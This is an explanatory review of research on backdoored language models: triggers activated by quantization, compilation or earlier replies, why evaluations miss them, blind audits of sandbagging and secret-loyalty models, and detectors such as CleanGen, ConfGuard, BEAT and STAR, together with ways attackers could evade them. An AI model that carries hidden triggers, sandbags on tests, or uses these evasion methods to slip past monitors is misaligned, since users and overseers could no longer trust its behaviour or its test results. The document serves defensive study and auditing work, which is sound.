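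Gloaguen and colleagues argue that an attack can be serious even if it works for only some users, which is reasonable for a model with thousands of downloads. If the attacker guesses the user's choices wrongly, the model again behaves normally. The tests cover only the advertising payload. The jailbreak may be less sensitive to the user's choices, because ordinary fine-tuning already pushes a model towards compliance.

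### A test with 4-bit weights

Because the attacker's training randomly shifts the weights, rounding them or adding noise can also activate the backdoor, a side effect that defenders can use. Gloaguen and colleagues quantized the small Llama model with the advertising payload before any fine-tuning. It mentioned the brand in 0.3% of answers at 16 bits, 0.4% at 8 bits and 91.8% at 4 bits, compared with 48.3% after fine-tuning in the main experiment. Adding random noise to the weights instead of quantizing them produced rates of up to 99.1%.

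These results suggest a test for hidden behaviour that takes little compute. Before fine-tuning a downloaded model, a user can quantize it to 4 bits and compare its answers with those of the original. At 8 bits, the rounding errors are apparently too small to activate the hidden behaviour. The test doesn't depend entirely on the random shifts in the attacker's training, because the 4-bit model still mentioned the brand in 55.5% of answers without them.

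The evidence comes from one 1-billion-parameter model and one conspicuous payload. A tester looking for a jailbreak would have to include harmful requests and allow for the damage that compression does to any model. NLLB's rate was 5.1% with two of the three 4-bit quantizers, so a test that uses only one quantizer could miss a backdoor designed for another. An attacker who expects the test could also try to train the model to pass it, which nobody in these studies attempted.

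The same weakness makes the backdoor less useful to an attacker, because someone who downloads the model and quantizes it to 4 bits without fine-tuning it would see the advertising at once and might report it.

### Backdoors that depend on a compiler

A compiler rearranges a model's calculations to run faster on particular hardware. It leaves the weights alone, and with exact arithmetic the results should be the same. But computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of the steps can change the result. A machine that kept three digits would work out 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right as 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101.

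Such differences are normally far too small to affect what a model writes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, trained models to be unusually sensitive to them. Their first attack targets specific inputs, which the attacker must know in advance and train for separately. The attacker adjusts the model until the right next token is only barely more likely than a wrong one, so that the tiny difference from compilation makes the wrong one more likely. In one example, a model classified a complimentary sentence about a film director as negative only after compilation. The targeted inputs need no trigger, and other inputs should get normal answers.

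The second attack works on any input to which a trigger has been added. It differs from a trigger-token backdoor only in that the trigger consists of numbers in the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than words. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no control over the finished system, so it isn't clear how the trigger would get into that representation.

They tested this second attack on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and four tasks, including medical questions and commands for robots. With the compiler setting the attacker had planned for, the payload appeared in 70% to 100% of cases, averaging about 90%. Without compilation, the same models correctly answered about 93% of inputs containing the trigger. They correctly answered every input that lacked the trigger, with or without compilation.

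The attacker has to predict which compiler setting the user will choose, because different settings produce different rounding errors. It is unclear how much a wrong guess lowers the attack's success rate. Wang and colleagues write that the average success rate with another setting was about 74%, but the individual results in their table average 61%. In the same table, the uncompiled models answered only 58% of triggered inputs correctly. These are supposedly the same models that scored 93% in the other test, and changing the compiler setting shouldn't affect a model that hasn't been compiled.

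A backdoor that relies on such small numerical differences is probably fragile. Wang and colleagues suggest several ways to disrupt it, such as changing the numerical precision or the number of inputs the model processes together, and conclude that light fine-tuning is an effective defence. A company that fine-tunes a model before compiling it might remove this backdoor by accident, but fine-tuning could also activate the backdoor that Gloaguen and colleagues built.

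## Why standard evaluations miss these backdoors

Before a company releases or adopts a model, it usually gives the model a large set of prompts and scores the replies. Such an evaluation can miss a backdoor if the activation condition never occurs during the tests, if the scoring doesn't detect the payload, or if the company deploys a different version of the system from the one it tested.

### How often a test meets the condition

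Suppose each test meets the condition with probability $q$, and the tests are independent. One test misses the condition with probability $1-q$, so the chance that all $n$ tests miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once, a tester needs roughly $3/q$ tests.

The answer-side backdoor activates when a certain ordinary word has appeared in one of the model's earlier replies. *The Model Plants the Trigger* gives the share of conversation rounds (a user's message and the reply to it) that contain the word in three public collections.

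| Collection | Rounds with the word | Chance that 1,000 random rounds all miss it | Rounds needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatAlpaca | 0.0201% | 0.82 | about 14,900 |
| UltraChat | 0.0569% | 0.57 | about 5,260 |
| WildChat | 0.1929% | 0.15 | about 1,550 |

These figures overstate how well random conversations would test the model. A round counts even if only the user wrote the word, but the backdoor activates only if the word appears in the model's reply and a harmful request follows. If one in 100 of the next messages were harmful, the UltraChat frequency would fall from 0.0569% to 0.000569%, and 1,000 rounds would miss the full condition with probability 0.994.

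A safety team can improve on this by following every ordinary exchange with a harmful request, which brings $q$ back up to roughly the frequency of the word itself. Because the team doesn't know the word, it would still need thousands of two-turn conversations to be fairly sure that the word appears in at least one.

The formula also assumes that the tests differ from one another. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 replies, but if the condition is a topic, the team has still tried at most 100 topics. Repetition helps more against the answer-side backdoor, because the model may write the word in one reply to a question and not in another.

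### When more tests don't help

If the tests can't meet the condition, $q$ is 0 and the chance of missing the backdoor is $(1-0)^n = 1$, however large $n$ is. The answer-side backdoor responds to an earlier reply, so even a million one-message conversations can't trigger it. Tests that are too short also can't trigger the backdoors that count turns or tokens.

Testers normally start each test with a new conversation and an empty memory, so that one result can't influence another. This also prevents any condition from building up over several sessions, such as a stage recorded in an agent's notes, so the tests can miss backdoors that depend on one.

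The $q$ in the formula depends on the test set, not on how customers use the model, so adding a few long conversations to the test set may improve detection more than adding 10,000 short ones.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight harmful fine-tunes of OpenAI models, including a trigger-token backdoor and several attacks that work only when a request is in a particular form. The models looked relatively safe on a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, but severe failures appeared when the researchers put the same requests into the form each attack required.

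### Scoring that overlooks the payload

Meeting the condition is only the first step. The payload has to appear, and the scoring has to recognise it. If $a$ is the attack success rate and $s$ is the chance that the scoring recognises a payload, the chance of missing the backdoor becomes

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - q\,a\,s)^n$$

Suppose each of 1,000 tests has a 1% chance of meeting the backdoor's condition, and the payload appears 70% of the time when the condition is met. An evaluation that recognises every payload has about a 0.001 probability of missing the backdoor. If it recognises only one payload in ten, that probability rises to about 0.5. If it can't recognise the payload at all, it will always miss the backdoor, just as it would if the condition never occurred.

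Common scoring methods have different weaknesses.

| What the method checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Whether the reply contains a phrase such as "I cannot" | A reply that apologises and then helps |
| Whether the reply opens with a refusal | Help that begins after the opening |
| Whether the final answer is right | False reasoning, or a harmful action on the way to the answer |
| Whether the visible text looks harmful | Harm that depends on context or that the classifier doesn't recognise |

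The programming model that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned refused and then helped, so the first two methods would have passed most of its replies. One attack that Egler and colleagues tested has a similar effect, because the model mentions a safety concern and then answers anyway. Scoring by final answers would miss the early stages of the backdoor that Imu and colleagues built.

Automated classifiers that process the whole reply can fail too. In *Invisible Safety Threat*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) produced harmful content that a safety classifier labelled safe in every case.

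A judge model's instructions can also cause an evaluation to miss a backdoor. In the answer-side study, GPT-4o judged the replies to harmless follow-up messages, and the researchers told it to check only for harmful content and to ignore quality, relevance and correctness. The finding that at least 97% of these replies were normal therefore means only that GPT-4o flagged nothing harmful in them, and a backdoor that made the answers wrong would have passed the same check.

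A judge that catches every payload can still be of little use if it raises too many false alarms. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user expresses extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, even violently. It is supposed to behave normally in other conversations. The payload appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. Lamerton and Roger used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and compared its verdicts with human labels on 50 conversations. It agreed on 45, and all five errors were false alarms.

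The effect of such errors depends on how rare the payload is. Suppose a judge catches every payload but also flags 5% of normal conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contains the payload, the judge will flag about 51 in every 1,000, and only one of those will contain it. A reviewer who looks at ten of the 51 has about a 20% chance of seeing it. In their main set of audits, Lamerton and Roger avoided this problem by reading every flagged conversation. This is practical in a study but expensive for a service with millions of users.

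### Testing one system and deploying another

Even a thorough evaluation covers only the system the testers used. If a company then quantizes, prunes, compiles or fine-tunes the model, the change may activate a backdoor that no earlier test could have found.

Evaluations can also miss a backdoor when the software around the model differs from that in the finished product. Suppose a tester sends questions to a model one at a time through an API, while the company's chat app sends the whole conversation with every message. The weights are identical, but the answer-side backdoor can activate only in the app. Chat templates, adapters, system prompts and stored notes can also differ between the test and the finished product.

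The deployed version of a model can differ in safety from the tested version even without an attacker. Egler and colleagues included five harmless fine-tunes in their study, one of them on a language with little training data. That model sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers were not especially useful or coherent. A provider that tests only its original model would miss this change in the version its customer uses.

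Repeating the evaluation on the finished system solves this problem, but it doesn't make an unknown condition more likely to occur or a subtle payload easier to recognise.

### Traces on ordinary benchmarks

Some backdoors do affect ordinary test results. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training a few hundred backdoored models, based on six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared these with models trained similarly on clean data. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same on three benchmarks of common sense and science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, accuracy changed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points.

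The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak without the trigger. When the researchers added thousands of different strings to harmful requests, many besides the planted trigger made the models comply. A tester could notice this weakness without knowing that a trigger existed.

Other backdoors have side effects as well: both BrieFool and the jailbreak that fine-tuning activates cost some models points on ordinary tests.

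These traces are hard to use as a test. The TruthfulQA scores moved in both directions, so a buyer might mistake a 10-point rise for an improvement. The comparison also required a version of each model with the same kind of training but no backdoor, which a buyer who downloads only the finished model doesn't have. Without it, the buyer can't tell whether a change came from a backdoor or from ordinary fine-tuning.

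Hughes and colleagues argue that the simple training methods they used are unrealistic because nobody would deploy a model with such obvious damage. They consider a backdoor worth defending against only if it preserves the model's abilities and passes ordinary audits. This is a sensible way to choose what to study, but it assumes that organisations run those audits and act on the results, and many people download models without testing them.

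More careful training can leave much smaller traces. Lamerton and Roger compared their trained models with the originals on ordinary conversations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the tokens of the replies. It was below 0.006 for every model, so the trained models gave the originals' typical tokens probabilities at most about 0.6% lower on average. Some of this similarity is expected because the training penalised differences on the same kind of conversation. The result doesn't show that the models would also match on TruthfulQA.

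Such a comparison can reveal little, as an extra version of the 7-billion-parameter model shows. Lamerton and Roger trained this version without examples of when to behave normally, and its backdoor became much less precise.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Payload without the right condition | Payload for a different politician | Divergence in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with normal-behaviour examples | 1.5% | 0% | 0.0043 |
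| Trained without them | 22% | 19% | 0.0052 |

The two versions look almost equally harmless in ordinary chat and differ only in conversations that come close to the real condition. Testing many sensitive situations, including some that resemble each other, is therefore more likely to expose a badly made backdoor than testing a large sample of everyday questions.

### Blind audits

A blind audit measures how well testers can find problems in a model when they don't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. One team trains the models, some with hidden behaviour, and another team investigates them.

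*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a demanding exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. A red team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed honestly but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

This reverses the usual arrangement, because the unwanted behaviour is the default and the password turns it off. The testers could see the poor results from the start, but they had to decide whether a model was hiding its ability or was just weak.

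The "blue team" had 160 person-hours to examine the five models without training them. It classified one correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three that were not underperforming. The red team had trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts had mostly worked.

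The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of models that had been underperforming, which helped the team find the underperforming model it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the final score was still only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a general detection rate from one team and so few models.

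Egler and colleagues used an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, which let them run more than 1,400 audits. The agent gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. For each set of tools, it audited the eight harmful and five harmless models 20 times each. The table shows the share of audits that correctly identified a harmful model, at two limits on false alarms.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
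|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% |
| The standard harm benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| All three | 1.9% | 35.6% |
| Questions, training data and a benchmark it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| Every tool in the study | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The training data was useful because it let the agent guess the activation condition and then test the guess. The agent found 45.3% of the harmful models, with no false alarms, when it could adapt the benchmark to its suspicions, and 1.9% when it used the standard benchmark.

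The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on allowing one false alarm. There were 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows exactly one. If none are allowed, the detection rate falls to 6.2%. The harmless models were difficult cases, though, and the agent sometimes flagged real problems in them.

These rates also apply to a provider that has the customer's training data and the original model. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to inspect. When the agent could use only its own questions, it did little better than chance. Even a provider can't rely on the data if the attacker tampers with the training program rather than the data, as in the ninth-turn backdoor.

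Lamerton and Roger used the same five techniques throughout and varied what the auditor knew. The techniques included direct questions and replies that the auditor had started for the model. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each level of knowledge. They audited the three main models, the less precise version, and three more that they had trained with a larger share of clean data.

When the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, none of the 3,150 replies revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the activation condition. Asking about the condition probably doesn't meet it, because the user in the conversation has to express the extreme views.

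When the auditor knew the politician's identity, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of replies from the three main models and the less precise version. These are rates per reply. Although Lamerton and Roger call detection low, an auditor who asked all 30 questions would have seen the loyalty at least twice in each of these four models and never in the original models, which should be enough to justify a closer look.

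An auditor who didn't know the politician could try a list of likely ones. Testing 100 names with 30 questions each would take 3,000 questions, which is feasible. This might not work against an attack diluted with more clean data, because two of the three models trained that way revealed the loyalty in only one reply out of 30, and the third in none.

Telling an auditor what to look for can also produce false alarms. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, a program that automatically holds test conversations with a model, and told it both the politician and the condition. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but also in 70% of those with the smallest original model, which had not been trained to show it. A persistent auditor can sometimes talk a clean model into the behaviour it is looking for. Egler and colleagues mention the same limitation.

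*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger collection for such experiments, with 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and don't admit to it when asked. The automated investigator did best when other models helped it write varied prompts. Its success also depended heavily on the training method. Behaviour learned from documents was easier to find than behaviour learned from sample conversations, and further training against confession made behaviour harder to find. A detection rate from one set of models may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for another.

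### A public search for hidden triggers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three models. It said that each model behaved normally unless a hidden trigger caused "dramatically different behavior", according to the description quoted in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the models had 671 billion parameters each, and that contestants had access to their full weights and internal signals. Contestants also had a smaller model to practise on.

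*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports, citing the firm's later update, that about 15 people found the practice backdoor. Three people worked out both the trigger and the behaviour of one of the three large models, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. These results don't give a detection rate without the number of serious contestants. However, the contestants had far more information than an ordinary evaluator, who wouldn't know there was a backdoor to find.

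The three successes also count against Hughes and colleagues' claim that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what it is meant to do. The contestants knew only that the behaviour would be dramatic. The claim may still hold for less dramatic payloads.

The reason Hughes and colleagues give for it is better supported. They argue that every language model already contains countless responses that resemble backdoors. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes several. Certain harmless lines in the system prompt made one model write login code that handled passwords unsafely, while very similar lines did not. The effect persisted across repeated tests and looked like a hidden trigger with a harmful payload, but it was not the backdoor that Jane Street had planted.

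## Detecting a backdoor from text, token probabilities and internal signals

An ordinary evaluation finds a backdoor only if the payload appears and someone recognises it. Detectors look for other traces of the backdoor, such as an odd word in the prompt or a strange pattern in the model's probabilities. Each detector works only if the backdoor leaves the trace it looks for, and researchers designed most of them for trigger-token backdoors.

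| What the detector reads | What it assumes | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The condition is an odd or fragile piece of wording | The prompt and sometimes the reply |
| Token probabilities | The model is unusually sure of the payload | The probabilities and sometimes a second model |
| Replies to a known harmful request | The condition weakens refusals | The text of the replies |
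| Written reasoning | The input makes unlikely steps likely | The probabilities |
| Leaked training text | The model has memorised the attacker's examples | The model's weights |
| Internal states | The backdoor causes unusual activity inside the model | The model's weights |

### Odd words in the prompt

ONION, a filter that Fanchao Qi and colleagues published in 2020, assumes that a trigger looks out of place. A small language model calculates the perplexity of the prompt, then repeats the calculation with each word left out in turn. For a prompt $x$ and its word $w_i$, the suspicion score is

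$$\text{drop}_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without } w_i)$$

Suppose someone asks the cooking assistant "How long should I bake S bread?" and the perplexity is 600. Removing S lowers it by 540, to 60, so ONION flags S. If the user asks the same question without S, the perplexity starts at 60 and no deletion lowers it by much, so ONION flags nothing. The same would happen if the question came on the ninth turn of a conversation, or after a reply containing a self-written trigger.

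ONION is unreliable even against inserted strings. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on jailbreak backdoors in three models, allowing false alarms on 5% of clean inputs. ONION caught 60% to 87% of prompts when the trigger was a phrase or a long passage, but at most 4% when the trigger was a single word.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a detection only if deleting the suspicious words stopped the payload. By this measure, ONION caught between 2.7% and 54.2% of prompts containing rare words, depending on the dataset. They say ONION fails because it looks for fixed words and so misses triggers made of sentence structure or style. That can't explain the 2.7%, because inserted rare words are what ONION looks for.

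Back-translation checks for a backdoor by translating the prompt into another language and back, then seeing whether the model's reply changes. It relies on the assumption that the backdoor's condition depends on exact wording. Yi and colleagues tested it by translating English prompts into German and back. It caught from 0% to 100% of the triggered prompts, depending on the model, the trigger and the benchmark.

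A good translation keeps the meaning, so a topic or a request for brevity should survive it. BrieFool mostly survived when He and colleagues translated prompts into Chinese and back. Rewording also can't change the number of turns or undo quantization. It might break a condition that requires an exact length, because the new prompt may be a few tokens longer or shorter.

A defender could also apply ONION and back-translation to the model's earlier replies. ONION would probably still miss a trigger in a reply if the trigger is an ordinary word that fits its sentence. Back-translation might happen to replace that word with a synonym and so remove the trigger. These are inferences from how the methods work, since neither study tested such backdoors.

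### Comparing the suspect with a second model

CleanGen examines the reply instead of the prompt, so the defender doesn't need to know where the condition sits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, compare the suspect model with a reference model, which may be less capable but mustn't come from the same attacker. For every token $x_t$ that the suspect model proposes, they calculate

$$s_t = \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

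If $s_t$ is 20 or more, the software discards the token and uses one from the reference model.

Suppose the cooking assistant has a backdoor that advertises an invented butter brand, Goldfield. After "Spread the toast with", the assistant gives "Goldfield" a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 90, so "Goldfield" is replaced with a word from the reference model, perhaps "butter". If the assistant then generates "and" with a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives it 0.4, the ratio is 1.25 and the word stays.

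The researchers tried this on five attacks.

| Attack | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection, slanted answers | 35% | 2% |
| Virtual prompt injection, extra line of code | 45% | 0% |
| AutoPoison | 20% | 0% |
| Chat backdoor, one turn | 77% | 3% |
| Chat backdoor, several turns | 65% | 2% |

CleanGen has passed a direct test on generation-time backdoors in the broad sense, because it was effective against virtual prompt injection, which needs no inserted string. It preserved the quality of ordinary answers, but generation took 1.3 times as long on average. Attack success rates stayed at or below 5% even when the reference model had a backdoor from a different attack.

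A probability can't exceed 1, so $s_t$ can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.05 or less. An attacker could therefore evade CleanGen by avoiding such tokens and spreading the payload over many tokens that the suspect model makes only modestly likelier. If ten tokens were each three times likelier in the suspect model, the passage would be $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times likelier, yet CleanGen would keep every token. The slanted answers from virtual prompt injection evidently didn't spread the payload this thinly.

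Legitimate fine-tuning can also make a model assign high probability to words that the reference model rates as unlikely. Wang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector by checking how far its output differed from the normal output of the model being tested. The detector flagged an average of 54% of clean prompts on one set of common-sense questions, compared with 2% on a set of ordinary chats. They suspect the higher rate arose because the reference model and the model being tested differed too much in size and training.

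CleanGen should also work when the condition is a turn number or an earlier reply, if both models receive the whole conversation. For a backdoor that quantization activates, the published full-precision model might serve as the reference, because the attacker trained it to behave well. This would break the stated rule, since the model comes from the same attacker, but it would assign the payload a low probability while its own backdoor stayed inactive. Li and colleagues tested neither idea, and running the full-precision model would cancel the memory savings that led the user to quantize.

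### Unusually steady confidence

ConfGuard needs no second model. It assumes that the payload is a fixed sequence of words which the model saw so often in training that it now reproduces it almost without variation. If the training set has $|D|$ examples, a share $\lambda$ of them end in the payload, and training passes over the data $E$ times, the model sees the payload

$$F = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

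times. With 10,000 examples, three passes and a poisoning rate of 10%, that makes 3,000 times, while the model sees each clean answer only three times.

ConfGuard counts how many times in a row the most likely next token has a probability above 0.99. If the count exceeds ten, it stops the reply.

An ordinary recipe might begin "Preheat the oven to", with all four tokens above 0.99 probability, so the count of consecutive tokens above 0.99 reaches four. The next token could be one of several temperatures, so its probability is perhaps 0.55 and the count returns to zero. If a backdoor makes the assistant recite a twelve-token advertisement with every probability above 0.99, the count reaches eleven before the advertisement is finished.

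Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models and three datasets, with rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. On average, it caught 94% to almost 100% of payloads for each combination of model and dataset. It wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of replies on the chat dataset, and up to 19% on one set of common-sense questions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a service with 10,000 ordinary conversations a day would get about 500 false alarms a day. ConfGuard increased the time per reply from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

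These tests cover some conditions that ONION can't detect, such as a sentence structure or a style, because they aren't inserted strings. But the payloads were all fixed strings, such as a command or a link.

A free-form payload probably wouldn't produce the same signal. Suppose the 1,000 poisoned examples contain 1,000 different harmful answers. The model is trained on each one three times, as often as on each clean answer, so there is no particular reason for it to assign every word a probability near 1. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. A trigger made the models' output nearly deterministic when the payload was a fixed sentence, but narrowed it much less when the payload was insecure code.

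If so, ConfGuard should catch the fixed useless reply that Lu and colleagues' models gave from the ninth turn on, because the counter doesn't depend on what activated the backdoor. It would probably miss most jailbreaks and slanted answers, as well as the subtler version of Lu and colleagues' attack, in which the models answered with one relevant sentence. If the fixed payload is ten tokens or fewer, such as a brand name, the payload alone can't trigger detection. Nobody in the study tested these cases. False alarms are likely when a model correctly recites a licence or a famous poem, since it will have memorised those too.

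### A harmful request as a probe

A detector for jailbreak backdoors can ignore the varied harmful answers and watch for the loss of refusals that they have in common. BEAT, the method in *Probe Before You Talk*, uses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. Before the model answers a user's message $x$, the defender attaches $x$ to this request, the probe $p$, and measures how much the reply to the probe changes:

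$$D\big(M(\cdot \mid p),\; M(\cdot \mid p + x)\big) > \epsilon$$

$M$ is the distribution of the model's replies, $D$ is the distance between two distributions, and $\epsilon$ is the threshold distance above which the defender treats the message as triggered.

Suppose the cooking assistant has a jailbreak backdoor triggered by S, and it refuses the probe ten times out of ten. It still refuses all ten times when a question about bread is attached to the probe, but it refuses only once when a message containing S is attached. The defender can block that message without knowing what S is. The method needs only text, so it works on a model behind an API. The standard version collects ten replies and looks at about the first ten words of each.

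Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on five models that other researchers had backdoored through human feedback. BEAT caught every triggered message at a false alarm rate of 5%. They also measured how often it rated a random triggered message as more suspicious than a random clean one. This averaged 99.6% in the main tests but fell to 93.7% when the trigger was a sentence structure, perhaps because attaching the message to another text changes that structure. Using three probes raised the 93.7% to 96.5%.

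BEAT can't detect wrong answers or advertising, because neither changes how the model responds to a harmful request. It could also miss a jailbreak that starts with a refusal. The programming model that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned often refused at first and became harmful later, so a ten-word sample wouldn't show the change. Longer samples made detection worse because they include varied reasons for refusing.

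The published version of BEAT would miss the answer-side backdoor, because the user's latest message contains no trigger and attaching it to the probe changes nothing. A defender could instead copy the whole conversation, replace the latest message with the probe, and check whether the model still refuses. This should reveal any jailbreak that depends on the conversation so far, whether the condition is a word, a turn number or a length. The extra replies would take more compute in long conversations, and the study does not test this method.

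### Improbable steps in the reasoning

An attack through the prompt can leave the model's weights clean. In that case CleanGen can't help, because it needs backdoored weights to compare with clean ones. In *STAR*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) instead compare the model with itself, assuming that false reasoning is likely when the attacker's input is in the model's context and unlikely when it isn't.

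After the model has written its reasoning, the software runs it once more on the reasoning alone, without the instructions or the question. For each reasoning token $r_t$ it calculates

$$s_t = \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t})$$

where $x$ is everything the model received. A single large value proves little, since a number copied from the question would also be hard to guess without it. STAR therefore keeps a running total,

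$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - 2)$$

and raises an alarm when $g_t$ passes 8.5. It ignores the first few tokens, for which there is too little context.

In the egg problem, a BadChain attack might add a step that multiplies the correct answer by 2.1. The word "multiply" might have a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.001 without it. The difference between the natural logarithms is 6.8, so the total rises to 4.8. If "2.1" has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.002, it adds about 4.2 more, which brings the total to 9.0, and STAR flags the reply. A word like "eggs", at 0.8 and 0.4, would have lowered the total by 1.3.

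The researchers tested STAR on two versions of BadChain and an attack hidden in the instructions. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the ranking score was at least 98.9% for every attack and question set. The score was as low as 75% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that performance is stable whatever the model's size. For one test of the Llama model, the paper also gives two different values for a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, 0.997 in the text and 0.888 in the table.

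An attacker who knows about the ignored tokens can try to evade detection by putting the false premise at the very start. For one model on common-sense questions, this lowered STAR's ranking score to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, but it also cut the attack's success rate by 87 percentage points.

Park and colleagues suggest that STAR would also work on backdoors in the weights, but leave the test to future work. The formula gives reason to doubt this. In DarkMind, the malicious rule is in the app's instructions, so removing the input removes the rule, and STAR might well detect the difference. If an attacker trained the same rule into the weights, the words that activate it would be in the earlier reasoning, which STAR keeps in both calculations. The false step could then be likely both times, leaving little difference to detect. The same applies to a quantized model that reasons falsely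 whatever the prompt.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The methods so far monitor a model while it is in use. A buyer would rather check the model before using it, and one way is to work out the trigger from the weights. Trying candidate strings one by one takes too long, so Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to leak candidates. They assume it has memorised some of the attacker's training examples, including the trigger.

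Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue 510 times with different generation settings. Some of the results resemble training examples. The scanner collects fragments that keep recurring and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts to look for three signs of a trigger:

- The fragment's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
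- The model becomes more certain of its output.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the fragment.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In larger models, the share of the trigger required varied. Training the model to ignore strings close to the trigger would presumably make a working string harder to find.

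According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose payload was a fixed sentence, and found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample that small is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 21%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models.

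A generation-time backdoor may have no trigger string to reconstruct. If the model had memorised its training examples, they could still leak and reveal a topic or a payload. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested for this memorisation in a backdoor whose condition was based on meaning, and found only weak evidence of it. The paper didn't test the full scanner, but its finding is a reason not to assume that the 36 out of 41 result would carry over. Where the trigger is a phrase in a chat template, the weights contain no poisoned examples to leak.

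A scanner can also start from the payload. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, which relies on the assumption that a backdoored model given the first token of the attacker's text will complete the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries possible first tokens on clean prompts and looks for suspiciously consistent continuations. It doesn't need to find the condition that activates the backdoor, so it might detect a fixed payload that appears on the ninth turn. Like ConfGuard, it has much less evidence to use when the payload varies with the request.

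### Training a model to report its own trigger

In another approach, the model itself generates the candidate triggers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues call the result backdoor self-awareness in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025). They assume that the defender knows the payload, such as compliance with harmful requests, and that the trigger is a short string somewhere in the input.

Asking directly doesn't work. A model that has learned "this string leads to a harmful answer" usually can't state the reverse, that harmful answers come from this string. The researchers first trained their models on reversed examples, with answers as the prompts and questions as the replies. This barely helped, so they added reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a high reward more likely. The model proposes a trigger, and the software adds it to ten prompts and measures the share $a$ that produce the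 payload. With $\ell$ as a score that favours short triggers, the reward is

$$R = \frac{a + a\ell}{2}$$

If a one-word candidate works on eight prompts out of ten and has a length score of 1, its reward is 0.8. A candidate that never works has a reward of 0, even if it is short.

Across five backdoors, the overlap between the proposed trigger and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match, was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards. For four of the backdoors, the reward jumped from near zero to a high value within a short stretch of training. A filter that looked for the recovered triggers in incoming prompts was right 95.6% of the time on average.

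The fifth model, which wrote insecure code, improved more gradually because it kept finding natural phrases that also led to insecure code. This is a problem for anyone using the method to decide whether a model has a backdoor, because the training rewards any short string that works. Contestants in the Jane Street puzzle found that harmless lines that nobody planted can change a model's code. "Self-awareness" may also be too strong a word for a search in which the software tests every guess and gives the model feedback on how well it did.

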